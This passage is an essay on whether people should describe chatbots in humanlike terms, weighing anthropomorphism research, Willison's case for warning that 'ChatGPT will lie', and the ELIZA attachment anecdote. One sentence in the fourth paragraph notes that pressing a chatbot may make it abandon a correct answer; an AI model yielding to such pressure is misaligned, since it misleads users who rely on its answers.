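Research on humanlike language gives other reasons for care. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in random shapes. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that humanlike terms can narrow what researchers try. For example, researchers may assume a model has to reason in ordinary language because people often seem to, or they may test it with exams designed for humans.

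Ibrahim and Cheng concede that such terms are often useful, and a rule against them has drawbacks. A user who is told "The chatbot thinks you want a recipe" quickly learns what has gone wrong and how to fix it. "It knows capitals but not birthdays" separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, which "it knows nothing" fails to do. A teacher who dislikes "knows" can give the same information by saying that the chatbot is usually right about capitals and often wrong about birthdays. Whether the mental words are literally true is also still disputed, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls this one of the central outstanding questions in cognitive science. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, strongly humanlike language changed what people thought about models but did not make people agree with wrong answers more often overall.

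Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argues for using the word "lie" in public warnings. Willison, who writes about software, agrees that language models have no intentions or opinions, but he thinks it is more urgent to stop people believing false answers than to stop them seeing the models as sentient. "ChatGPT will lie to you" gives that warning in five words. To show how readers can lose the warning among corrections to its wording, he writes a version that replaces "lies" with "hallucinates", then with "confabulates", and then rejects that word too.

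Willison is right that a warning has to be short enough to remember, but he offers no evidence that telling people chatbots lie improves their judgment. The word "lie" is also misleading, because a liar knows the truth and hides it. A user who takes the word literally may press the chatbot to admit the truth. If the chatbot was guessing, it has no truth to reveal, and if it was right, the pressure may make it change a correct answer. Willison's closing slogan, "Don't trust anything it says!", has the same fault as "it has no beliefs", since it applies equally to good and bad answers. He doesn't follow the slogan himself, as the article lists jobs he had recently given to language models, such as converting a log into another format, where he could check the result.

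If people respond to chatbots as persons whatever anyone tells them, the dispute over words may matter less than either side thinks. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU.Ethics and Technology, opens with the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. She had watched him write the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The post argues that people need to know that a chatbot is a mechanism, but that knowing this doesn't protect them from harmful attachment, which often comes from what they want rather than what they know. *The Embodied Hijack* cites supporting research in which people kept seeing a mind in a system after researchers told them it was artificial.

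This is a strong objection to relying on facts about how models work to prevent attachment, but a weaker one to teaching people how to judge answers, because people can be attached to a program and still check what it tells them. Weizenbaum's secretary could have wanted privacy with ELIZA and still looked up a train time in the timetable.
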